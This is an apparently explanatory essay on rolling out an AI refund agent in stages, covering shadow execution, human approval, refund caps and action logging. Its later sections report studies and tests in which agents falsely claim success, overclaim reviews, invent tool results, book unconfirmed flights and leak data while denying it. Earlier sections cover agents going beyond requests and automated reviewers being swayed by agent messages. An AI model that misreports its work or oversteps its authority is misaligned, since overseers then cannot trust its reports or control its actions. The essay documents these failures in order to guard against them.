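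Some of those 60 refunds may be right. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. Human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies. The proportion in a shop could be quite different, but somebody still has to review the disagreements before counting them against the agent. Reviewing 100 disagreements at five minutes each takes about a day. The reviewer shouldn't know which decision was the agent's, and should also check a sample of the agreements, because the same doctored photo can fool both the agent and the staff.

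People also disagree with one another, so perfect agreement isn't a sensible target. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a system that contacts caregivers to fill home-care shifts. Its developers train a small model to replace a large one and compare its decisions with the large model's recorded ones. They judge the result against how often the large model makes the same decision when given the same case again, and add a blinded human evaluation. The shop could have two employees decide the same 200 tickets separately. If they agree on 94%, an agent that agrees with staff on 95% is at about the limit of what this measure can show.

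Even with a high agreement rate, the agent might not be safe. The rate gives a wrong 4-dollar refund the same weight as a wrong 4,000-dollar one, and a week of ordinary tickets may include nobody trying to trick the agent. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, lists agreement with human decisions as evidence for promotion, along with policy violations, incidents, abstentions and how often people override the agent. It leaves the thresholds to each organisation. In shadow execution, the shop can count policy violations and abstentions, but not overrides, because nobody sees the proposals in time to override them. It also can't observe incidents with customers, because the agent's refunds are never issued.

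The comparison also stops being fair if staff see the agent's drafts. The drafts can change what staff write, for better or worse, so the records are no longer an independent check on the agent. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare* evaluated a system that gave live advice to clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, though some clinicians may have intended the same treatment anyway. In another 118 cases, the final notes no longer contained a risk that had been present in the clinician's first version.

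For the same reason, the shop can't assume that drafts are accurate because reviewers accept most of them. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a reviewer may edit a draft lightly because it is good or because they barely looked at it.

### What medicine learned from silent trials

The largest body of experience comes from medicine. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* included 75 of the 891 articles found in a search for trials published from 2015 to 2025. The great majority reported technical measures, such as precision or how well the model ranked sick patients above healthy ones. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was true of the patients in that clinic, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The researchers running the trials also gave relatively little attention to the people who would use the tool. According to Adelaide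 University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some of the measures weren't clinically useful, and there are no formal guidelines for silent trials.

A shop could easily make the same mistake, because it can get agreement rates and response times directly from the logs, but somebody has to look at the photo or ask the warehouse to find out whether a lamp arrived broken.

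The correct answer can be difficult to establish even in a careful trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney condition, in infants. The researchers counted a case as obstructive if the patient had surgery. They acknowledge that surgery depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences, so they were scoring the model against another human decision. For pathology, *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) suggests using a consensus of several experts, additional laboratory tests or later outcomes instead. For refunds, the equivalents would be a second reviewer, the courier's records, and any disputes or repeat claims in the following months.

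The hydronephrosis trial was still useful because it showed that the model performed worse on the hospital's current patients than it had in development. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to differences in the patients' ages, the proportion of left to right kidneys and the image formats, and add that comparing the two groups beforehand could have saved the effort. A shop that tested its agent on last winter's tickets should check how this month's tickets differ before it starts a shadow run.

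According to Yousef and colleagues, a silent trial can test a tool's accuracy on incoming cases, its reliability, its speed and its compatibility with live data. It can't show that the tool saves time, changes decisions or improves patients' health, because nobody uses its output. The shop's agent might propose the right refunds and still create more work than it saves once staff have to check them.

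Researchers also use "shadow" for studies further from live work. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* calls its comparison, based on 493 past hospital admissions, "shadow-mode". The model's choices matched a set of prescribing rules more closely than the clinicians' did, but the study warns against taking this as evidence of patient safety. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) put studies whose outputs don't guide care in a separate category from live monitoring, so that readers don't mistake one kind of evidence for the other. The shop should likewise keep its shadow and live results separate.

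Medical trials are less useful for studying invented replies, because most of the measures in the scoping review suit models that make one prediction per case. Such models never have to continue after a suppressed write.

### What self-driving research found

Driving researchers have measured what happens when a system's own choices shape its next situation. In open-loop testing, a driving model predicts the car's path at each moment of a recorded drive. Researchers typically score each prediction by its distance from the human driver's path, and the recording continues regardless of what the model predicted. In closed-loop testing, usually in a simulator, the model drives the car, so its choices affect the situations it faces next.

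Shadow execution on support tickets is close to open-loop testing, because each new run starts from a conversation that staff have conducted. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives four reasons why the two kinds of test disagree, and each has a counterpart in the shop:

- Open-loop tests only put the model in situations that a competent driver got into. The shop's agent never has to recover from its own confusing message.
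- They penalise valid alternatives. Sending a new lamp may be as good as a refund, but it counts as a disagreement.
- Other road users don't react to the model. Customers don't react to the agent's drafts either.
- Closed-loop results also depend on the car's controls and the simulator. In live use, the agent's results depend on the executor and the payment system too.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores for models with both open-loop and closed-loop results. Across seven models, they report a statistically non-significant rank correlation of −0.36 between error, measured as distance from the human path, and closed-loop driving score. If error predicted driving score perfectly, the correlation would be −1, because models with smaller errors would score higher. Recalculating from the scores in their table gives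 only about −0.14. The model with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score, and the model with the best driving score ranked fourth on error.

A different open-loop score did much better. It is based on whether the predicted path would cause a collision or leave the road, and how far it would take the car. Across eight models, its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. The sample is small, the models also differed in their sensors and training data, and the closed-loop test was itself a simulation. Still, the result suggests that the shop should judge proposals by their likely consequences as well as their resemblance to staff decisions. For example, it could check whether the agent offered more than the customer paid and whether the delivery record supports the claim.

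Even the better score ranked some models wrongly. SafeDrive, a very cautious model, came third in the open-loop test but fifth in the closed-loop test, where it lost points for driving too slowly. An agent that passes every awkward ticket to staff would look similarly good in shadow execution, so the shop should count how many tickets it passes on.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the effects of small deviations accumulate. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds scores only a little worse in an open-loop test, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, fall behind schedule and run out of time. They haven't tested this explanation directly. Something similar could happen with refunds. A refund agent might ask for a photo it doesn't need, which in shadow execution is a minor difference from what staff did. In live use, the customer might wait a day, lose patience and dispute the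 charge with the bank.

Other studies show that open-loop tests have some value, within limits. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest open-loop error was also the worst driver, but the one with the smallest error wasn't the best, so such a test may be good enough to reject a very poor system. Comparing versions of a single system should be easier, and Wang and colleagues cite research from Waymo, a self-driving company, in which open-loop and closed-loop results improved together within one family of models. But among 20 saved versions of one driving model in *iPad* (2025), those that scored better on avoiding collisions in recorded traffic tended to do worse in the closed-loop test, possibly because the recorded cars couldn't react. A new version of the shop's agent may likewise agree with staff slightly more often than the old one and still do worse with customers.

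### Published figures for language-model agents

As of early November 2026, no organisation appears to have published results from a shadow run of a language-model agent with suppressed writes. Companies may well do such runs without publishing the figures. A shop therefore has no outside benchmark for a normal agreement rate or for the accuracy of stand-in replies.

The closest published figures concern a monitor that checks the work of a production agent. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that its developers first let the monitor record its verdicts without enforcing them. On the first day, a rule against repetitive text wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. In live use, this false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then raised no alarm during a 26-day shadow period from 30 June to 25 July.

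The first day shows the value of shadow execution, because real data exposed a fault before it could do any harm. The quiet period is weaker evidence, because a monitor with an 11% chance of a false alarm each day would still have 26 quiet days in a row about one time in twenty. The quiet days also don't show whether the monitor would catch a real fault, which the developers tested separately with six cases offline. And the monitor only gives verdicts, so it never has to continue from a made-up reply as a refund agent would.

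## Human approval and the first live actions

Shadow execution can't show what would have happened if the refunds that only the agent proposed had been sent. Once the executor sends real refunds, the results can be observed. Stripe accepts or refuses the payment, the customer is satisfied or disputes the charge anyway, and a wrong refund costs money. Customers also adapt, for example by telling each other which phrase reliably produces a refund.

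The cautious way to begin is to have a person approve each action. IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. For hospital laboratories, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests holding any tool call that would alter a medical record until a person approves it. At this stage the shop learns what happens after the refunds its staff approve, but not what would have happened if they had approved the ones they rejected.

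### What the approver needs to see

An agent has to request approval before it makes a payment, because a checkpoint afterwards records consent too late, as Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. The request also has to describe the effect of the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let everything through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without describing its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains.

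For the broken lamp, a useful approval screen would contain the following:

| Item | What the approver reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arguments | Refund 40 dollars on order 2041 to the original card | The call that the executor would send |
| Preview | Refunded total rises from 0 to 40 of the 90 dollars paid; the customer gets an email | The order record and Stripe |
| Reversibility | Staff can cancel until 2 p.m.; after that, the shop would have to ask for the money back | The shop's own list of tools |
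| Grounds | The customer's photo, the delivery record and the shop's rule on breakages | Links to the originals |

The grounds should be evidence that the approver can open, with the agent's own argument below it or left out. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate model reviews risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model doesn't get the agent's messages because they could persuade it to make a bad decision. When the engineers included those messages and the tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. People may be harder to persuade than a model, but an approver with 500 refunds to review will be tempted to read the agent's summary without opening the photo.

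### What approval, edit and rejection mean

An approval covers only one call, on the data in the preview. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to agents. They advise tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. If staff approve fifty lamp refunds in a row, the executor should still wait for approval before sending the fifty-first, unless somebody has separately decided to let it send such refunds without approval.

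An approver who edits a proposed refund agrees to a refund but not to the one proposed. If a staff member changes 40 dollars to 25, the executor should make a new preview for 25 dollars and send that. The shop should count the original proposal as a disagreement, because if edits counted as approvals, an agent that always got the amount wrong could still have a perfect record.

A rejection could mean "not this refund" or "no compensation on this ticket", and Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between the two. An agent that learns only that its 40-dollar refund was rejected may propose 39 dollars, or two refunds of 20. The shop could give its staff separate buttons for a wrong amount, missing evidence and no compensation.

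### How people approve in practice

Much of the data on human approval comes from Claude Code. As of March 2026, it asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, while *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't give the sample size for either figure. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with only 3% of permission prompts. Inattention to the prompts can't explain the whole gap, because a plan invites revision in a way that a single command doesn't.

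Many users eventually stop approving each action individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined interactive Claude Code sessions of people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening. That can work for code, because version control can restore most files, but interrupting a refund agent after it has sent a payment does not bring the money back.

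The same study covers 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Claude judged that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Having a human in the loop "in some way" is a much looser standard than approval of each action, and Anthropic had a limited view of the systems around the calls. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. A refund agent's main action is irreversible whenever it pays too much, so the 0.8% figure gives the shop little reassurance.

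Independent evidence also suggests that approvers often give requests little scrutiny. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

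*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured behaviour directly in an experiment where 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones (96 of 238) and 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they distinguished between the two, but not very well.

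Some of those approvals weren't really mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which does little harm. Without that item, the share falls to 32%. The unrequested $25 lounge pass, which 11 of the 34 approved, is closer to the shop's case. No real money was at stake, which may have made people careless.

Showing people fewer prompts didn't help in Yan's experiment. In a second group, a model handled eight of the actions and people decided on the other ten. They approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. People in a third group wrote their own rules in advance and mostly chose "ask me", then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that came back as prompts. That figure is only loosely comparable with the others, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. A session of 18 actions is also too short to show much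 about fatigue. All three groups reported feeling in control, so the shop can't find out whether approval works by asking its approvers.

In its largest test, which covered longer sessions, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the problem, because more than four in five of the testers who saw the command early approved it.

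Anthropic published this test to justify replacing manual approval with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and a developer would probably take more care with a live database. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, although not for what. Even if a motivated employee blocked dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, most would still get through.

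An automatic reviewer can provide an additional check, but it shouldn't replace human review. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer uses auto mode for all his own code but reviews by hand when the work affects other teams. The shop could divide its work similarly, with software checking ticket tags and staff reviewing refunds.

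### Good agent or inattentive approver

A 97% approval rate could come from an excellent agent with a careful approver, or from a poor agent with somebody who clicks through. Let w be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the approver rejects, and f the share of right proposals that the approver rejects by mistake. Then:

approval rate = 1 − [w × c + (1 − w) × f]

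Suppose f is 1% in two shops. In the first, 2% of proposals are wrong and the approver catches them all. In the second, 15% are wrong and the approver catches 14% of those, about the rate in Anthropic's test. Both approvers accept 97% of proposals. At 500 proposals a week, the first shop pays no wrong refunds, while the second pays about 65 a week, worth about $2,600.

A reliable agent can also make its approver less careful. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes automation bias as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has been reliable in the past. After approving 200 correct refunds in a row, it's hard to check the next one carefully.

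The shop can separate the two explanations by seeding the queue with proposals it knows are wrong and measuring c directly. Seeding is also a practical way to do the regular audits of human oversight that IMDA recommends. The shop could add ten seeds a week, such as a second refund on the same order, an amount above the price paid, or a photo of a different lamp. Staff should know that the queue contains seeds, but not which proposals are seeds. The executor must be unable to pay a seeded refund or message anyone about it, whatever the approver decides. Anthropic took the same precaution by changing only the text of the prompt.

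If staff catch 34 of 40 seeds in four weeks, their catch rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71 to 93%. If they also correctly reject 51 of the agent's own proposals in that time, the agent probably made about 60 wrong proposals (51 ÷ 0.85), of which about nine were paid. This estimate holds only if the seeds are as hard to spot as the agent's real mistakes. Crude seeds inflate the catch rate, so the best seeds are based on mistakes that somebody discovered late.

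If the catch rate is low, the shop should look at the workload before blaming anyone. In Yan's experiment, the people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, one employee could clear 500 refunds a week in a little over an hour. Opening the photo and the delivery record for each refund takes about two minutes, which adds up to about 17 hours a week.

### Limited live use

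Once the approval stage has gone well, the executor can begin sending some refunds without prior approval. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends conservative settings and limited permissions for a first release. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends a canary release, meaning a release to a small share of traffic, so that a fault missed in testing affects fewer users.

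The share limits how many customers a fault can reach but not how much each of them receives, so the shop also needs refund caps. The World Economic Forum suggests spending caps and rate limits to contain an agent's running costs, and both also work for refunds. The executor should enforce them, because the agent may not follow a cap that is only in its prompt. The cap should apply to the total refunded on each order, because a cap on each call would let the agent pay 180 dollars as two refunds of 90.

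A delay gives people a chance to cancel. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions. The action goes ahead unless the user stops it, and the user can still undo it later. The shop can't count on undoing a refund, so any cancellation has to happen before payment. The executor should therefore hold refunds in its own queue instead of relying on Stripe's brief cancellation period, and check the order again before sending each refund. Because refunds go out unless they are stopped, the delay only protects the shop if a person or program examines the queue. A simple program could look for several refunds to one address or a new message from the customer saying that the parcel has turned up.

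The agent also needs an automatic stop. In Claude Code's auto mode, three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session return the user to manual approval. If there is no user to ask, the program ends. The shop can likewise return to human approval when the executor's checks block three refunds in a row. This is better than shutting the agent down, because customers still get answers.

AWS warns that an unpractised rollback may fail when a team needs it, and advises triggering one deliberately. Its rollback restores the previous version of the agent but does not reverse refunds already sent. The World Economic Forum asks organisations to confirm before going live that they can pause the agent, revoke its access and revert the workflow without delay. In the shop, an employee could place a few small orders and let the agent queue refunds for them. A colleague would then trigger the stop,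 withdraw the payment key, and check that no refunds go out and that the tickets reach staff. They should time this, because the agent can keep sending refunds until the shutdown is complete.

### Why to assign tickets at random

Starting the agent on easy tickets makes its error rate look lower than it will be at full volume. Suppose 80% of refund cases are routine, and the agent gets 1% of those and 16% of the harder ones wrong. In a trial with 50 routine refunds a week, it would make an average of one mistake every two weeks. Based on that rate, the shop would expect five wrong refunds a week at its full volume of 500, but it would get 20, because the error rate over all cases is 4%.

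Selection can also happen unintentionally. If the agent works nights, it gets different customers. If staff can take tickets from its queue, they may take the interesting ones. A random draw prevents both. The shop can still exclude some cases on purpose, such as refunds above the cap, but then it learns nothing about those cases from the trial.

The shop should randomly select customers rather than tickets, and keep each customer in the same group. Otherwise a customer whom staff have refused can keep writing until the agent answers. The shop should also count every ticket assigned to the agent, including those it passes to staff, so that handing over difficult tickets doesn't make the agent look better.

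### The refund agent at 10% of volume

With a tenth of customers, the agent gets about 200 tickets a week and proposes about 50 refunds, so some 2,000 dollars a week pass through it. The shop might choose these limits:

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Cap per order | 100 dollars; a person approves anything larger |
| Cap on all refunds sent without approval | 15 refunds and 500 dollars a day; 2,500 dollars a week |
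| Delay | Four hours in the executor's queue |
| Review | A staff member checks each day's refunds by the end of the next day; if the review is late, payments pause |
| Stop rule | Six wrong refunds, or 300 dollars in wrong refunds, within seven days |

Reviewing 50 refunds a week at five minutes each takes about four hours. If 4% of the refunds are wrong, the shop loses about 80 dollars in a normal week.

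The largest loss before the stop is much higher. Suppose staff have already found just under 300 dollars in wrong refunds this week, and the agent starts getting every refund wrong. It can pay out 500 dollars that day and another 500 the next, while the reviewer works through the first batch. By the time the stop takes effect, just under 1,300 dollars has been lost in seven days. Reviewing on the same day would cut this to about 800.

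The threshold of six wrong refunds a week balances false alarms against slow detection. An agent with a 4% error rate would trigger a false alarm in about 1.4% of weeks, while an agent with a 20% error rate would be stopped in about 95% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 12%, the threshold would stop the agent in only 56% of weeks, and the shop might need two or three weeks to notice. A threshold of three would react faster, but it would also stop the 4% agent in about one week in three.

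All of this depends on the reviewer recognising a wrong refund. If a doctored photo fools both the agent and the reviewer, the stop rule isn't triggered, and only the caps limit the loss. With a cap of 2,500 dollars a week, losses could reach 10,000 dollars in a four-week trial. The permission should therefore expire after four weeks unless somebody renews it.

The caps also don't protect customers who are wrongly refused a refund. About 150 of the agent's 200 weekly tickets end without a refund, and a wrong refusal costs the shop nothing until the customer leaves or disputes the charge. Shi and DiFranzo looked at 63 public papers and documents on agents and found a clear way to challenge an action in only one. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and companies may have procedures they don't publish. The shop can cheaply give customers a way to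 challenge refusals by including instructions for reaching a person in each one. The reviewer should also check a random sample of refusals each week, since some customers will give up without complaining.

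## Recording proposed, simulated and executed actions separately

The caps, the stop rule and the daily review all depend on the shop's log. Staff must be able to tell from it which refunds the agent proposed, which the executor sent and which reached the customer. By this point, the 40-dollar lamp refund may appear in the shop's files several times, from simulations, a shadow run and live use, but at most one of those entries should involve real money.

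### One record for each change of state

A simple order system keeps one row per refund and overwrites its status as the refund progresses. Suppose the status is "failed" after a timeout and changes to "succeeded" an hour later, when somebody finds the payment. The final status is correct, but the row no longer shows that the refund was marked "failed" for an hour, during which a colleague may have paid it again.

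The log should get a new record whenever an action changes state, and nobody should edit or delete earlier records. If a record is wrong, a later one should correct it and give the reason.

This applies to rejected actions too. Suppose the agent proposes 140 dollars, the executor rejects it as over the cap, and the agent proposes 95 dollars instead. A log of payments alone would contain only an ordinary 95-dollar refund. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with an email, and finds that current tools rarely record retries, fallbacks and approvals as separate steps. It also points out that a missing record is ambiguous, because the step may not have happened or the software may have failed to log it. So if a refund needs no approval, the log should name the rule that allows it instead of leaving a blank.

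Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe a tool call by seven elements: the chain of people and programs whose authority it uses, the operation, the target, the arguments, the limits of the permission, the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from. A staged rollout also needs fields for the stage and for whether the result was real. The shop could use these:

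| Field | What it contains | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | One identifier from proposal to confirmation, including retries | Staff can't match a payment to its approval |
| State | Proposed, previewed, approved, executed and so on | A proposal can pass for a payment |
| Stage | The stage of the agent version, such as shadow execution | Results from different stages get mixed |
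| Environment | The address and account to which the executor connected | A test that reached the live account goes unnoticed |
| Exact arguments | Order, payment, amount and currency | Nobody can check that the executor sent the approved amount |
| Versions | Model, instructions, tools, executor and order data | Engineers can't trace a fault to the change that caused it |
| Approver | The person or standing rule that agreed, and to what | Nobody can show who allowed the refund |
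| Time | When the event happened and when the record was added | A record added days later looks as if it had been there all along |
| Writer | The program or person that wrote the record | A claim by the agent looks like a fact from Stripe |
| Retry key | The idempotency key and the attempt number | A retry may pay twice |
| Result and origin | The reply, marked as real or stand-in | Invented successes count as payments |
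| Confirmation | Where and when a program or person checked the effect | A reply of "success" passes for a completed refund |

An action keeps its identifier only as long as the action is unchanged. If a staff member reduces a refund from 40 dollars to 25, the smaller refund is a new action with its own identifier and a link to the old one. A simulated replay of the same ticket also gets a new identifier but keeps the ticket number so that staff can compare the results.

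An engineer sets the stage, while the executor reads the environment from the connection it actually used, so the two can differ. In Anthropic's security exercises, the runs counted as simulations although their machines were online. A program that searches the shop's log for simulated actions in a live environment would catch that kind of mistake as soon as the executor wrote the record. The log should identify the account without containing its secret key.

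The origin of a result matters most after a shadow run. If the executor returns "refund succeeded" for each suppressed refund, one week adds about 500 successes worth 20,000 dollars to the log. An accountant who adds up every "succeeded" would then count 20,000 dollars in refunds that the shop never paid. The logging software can prevent some of these errors by rejecting any record marked "executed" that comes from shadow execution, and any record marked "confirmed" whose result is a stand-in.

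Surapani and colleagues also separate the source of an action's authority from the source of the content that prompted it. A customer's email can give a reason for a refund but can't authorise one. If the email includes the line "your manager has already approved this", the approver field stays empty until the approval system fills it.

### Stored predictions and later corrections

In shadow execution, the agent's proposal is a prediction that staff will later confirm or contradict. The record of proposed actions stores it before staff decide, as GitHub recommends. Ordinary logs may lack the exact amount or the agent's version, and anyone who reconstructs a prediction from them later probably already knows what staff decided.

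Corrections need similar care. Suppose the agent proposed a 40-dollar refund and the order shows a 25-dollar refund the next day. A staff member may have looked at the photo and judged the damage minor, a nightly program may have deducted a voucher, or a new employee may have mistyped the amount. Only the staff member's judgement is good evidence that 40 dollars was wrong. GitHub therefore recommends recording whether a person or a program made the correction, which repository it came from, and how far the team trusts it.

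GitHub also recommends treating production events and later trusted human actions as authoritative, and keeping anything created for evaluation disposable. Its example uses one repository for live events, another for predictions, corrections and reports, and a temporary one for test writes. The shop's equivalents would be the live order system, the action log and the payment test account. If the live system and the log differ on whether a customer received money, staff should rely on the live system and add a correction to the log.

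### A timeout, recorded in full

If Stripe doesn't reply, the executor records the outcome as unknown, not as failed. A retry keeps the original action identifier and idempotency key and changes only the attempt number.

The executor should write the executed record, including the key, immediately before it sends the request. If the program then crashes, it can find the key when it restarts and resume the same attempt. If it wrote the record only after a reply, a crash between sending and recording could leave a paid refund with no trace in the log. Writing the record first means that a few executed records will belong to requests that never left the machine, so an executed record without a reply counts as an unknown outcome. Receiving systems don't keep idempotency keys forever, so the shop should check how long its payment company stores them and hand older unknown cases to a person.

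The table shows a log for the lamp refund. All six records have the same action identifier (A-7731), stage ("approval of each action"), account (live Stripe), agent version (12) and arguments (40 dollars on order 2041, to the original card).

| Time | State | What the record adds | Writer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:04 | Proposed | The agent asked for the refund | Executor | None yet |
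| 10:00:06 | Previewed | Refunded total would rise from 0 to 40 of 90 dollars; order version 7; no dispute | Executor, using the order database and Stripe | Calculated |
| 10:20:15 | Approved | Staff member 14 agreed to this amount on version 7, until noon | Approval system | None yet |
| 10:20:17 | Executed | Attempt 1, key K-7731 | Executor | None yet |
| 10:20:47 | Outcome unknown | No reply within 30 seconds | Executor | None |
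| 10:25:47 | Confirmed | Stripe lists one refund of 40 dollars with identifier A-7731 and status "succeeded" | Checking program, using Stripe | Real |

In the last step, the checking program can identify the right 40-dollar refund because the executor attached the action identifier to its request. If the program had found nothing at 10:25, the refund might still have been on its way, and the executor would have made a second attempt with key K-7731. If the customer's bank returns the money two weeks later, the log gets a seventh record with the state "failed", and the confirmed record stays unchanged. In a shadow run, the log would contain the proposal, any preview, and a record of the suppressed write and its stand-in reply.

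The agent also needs a reply between 10:20 and 10:25, and the wording of that reply affects what the agent tells the customer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, but the tool never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if the model asserted a value anyway or made up a reason for withholding it. Under a prompt that told the model to rely on the tool, none of its responses were dishonest when the tool's reply had the status "error", but 45.3% were when the status was "ok" and the value was redacted.

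The overall rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when one added sentence required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. The main tests used one fairly old model, though the researchers found the same failure in three others. The experiment also involved lookups, for which "error" was an accurate status. But after a payment timeout, an agent that reads "error" might propose the refund again. The executor should therefore reply that the outcome is unknown, that it is checking, and that the agent should not repeat the request or tell the customer that the shop has paid.

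### Why the agent can't fill in the result

An agent's closing message is not a reliable record of the result, because agents often report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and measures it in 9,876 published customer-service runs on τ²-bench, from eight model families. The benchmark's software compares the final state of the system with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed that check. Advani sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by their wording, and 91.5% of the 200 checked by hand were sorted correctly.

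The agent claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs. (The paper's introduction gives 44 to 52% for these two areas.) About one in ten of all airline and retail runs, including successful ones, ended with a false claim. In telecom, the agent claimed success in only 3% of failed runs (15 of 442). The simulated customer could check the state independently in telecom, while only the agent had access to it in the other two areas. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when a second party can check, but Advani doesn't claim to have shown it, because one area with 15 cases can't rule out other explanations.

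A second dataset avoids the problem of interpreting messages. In AppWorld, coding agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps and write "success" or "fail" into a database at the end. Agents using four older models, such as GPT-4o, wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. Advani left out two agent designs that always write "success" and 3,120 runs that stopped without an entry, so the figure doesn't describe AppWorld runs in general. A shop that copied this field into its log would have recorded three quarters of these failures as completed work.

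Having another model read the transcript helps little. Advani tried five models as judges, with several prompts. Given one false success from τ²-bench and one genuine success, the best combination of model and prompt would rate the false one as more suspicious 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence that the agent had done the job. A simple classifier based on word statistics reached about 83% on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged a tenth of all runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The shop can check refunds without either method by looking up the payment in Stripe.

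Agents also misreport work that leaves no change in a database. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve recent models to review sets of files, then checked the tool calls to see which files they had opened. They used a lenient test, in which one line found only in that file was enough to count it as opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent missed at least one file. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. In total, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading.

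Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably bring out the behaviour, so false claims may be much less common in other tasks. The result still gives the shop a reason to log lookups as well as writes. If the agent writes that the delivery record confirms the breakage, the approver should be able to see whether the agent opened that record.

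An agent can also act on a result it has not verified. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. In one test, an agent had to book flights through a browser. It clicked the payment button, and the tool's reply included an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent only waited, then announced that a message confirmed the payment, although the browser was still on the payment page. After another click, again without a snapshot, it claimed to see the reservation details and created two real Google Calendar events with flight numbers, times and the status "confirmed". It then told the user that the booking was complete. Anyone who opened the calendar later could have mistaken the agent's own entries for independent confirmation.

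In another of these tests, a refund agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, listed them in its message to the customer, and then reported that it had not revealed them.

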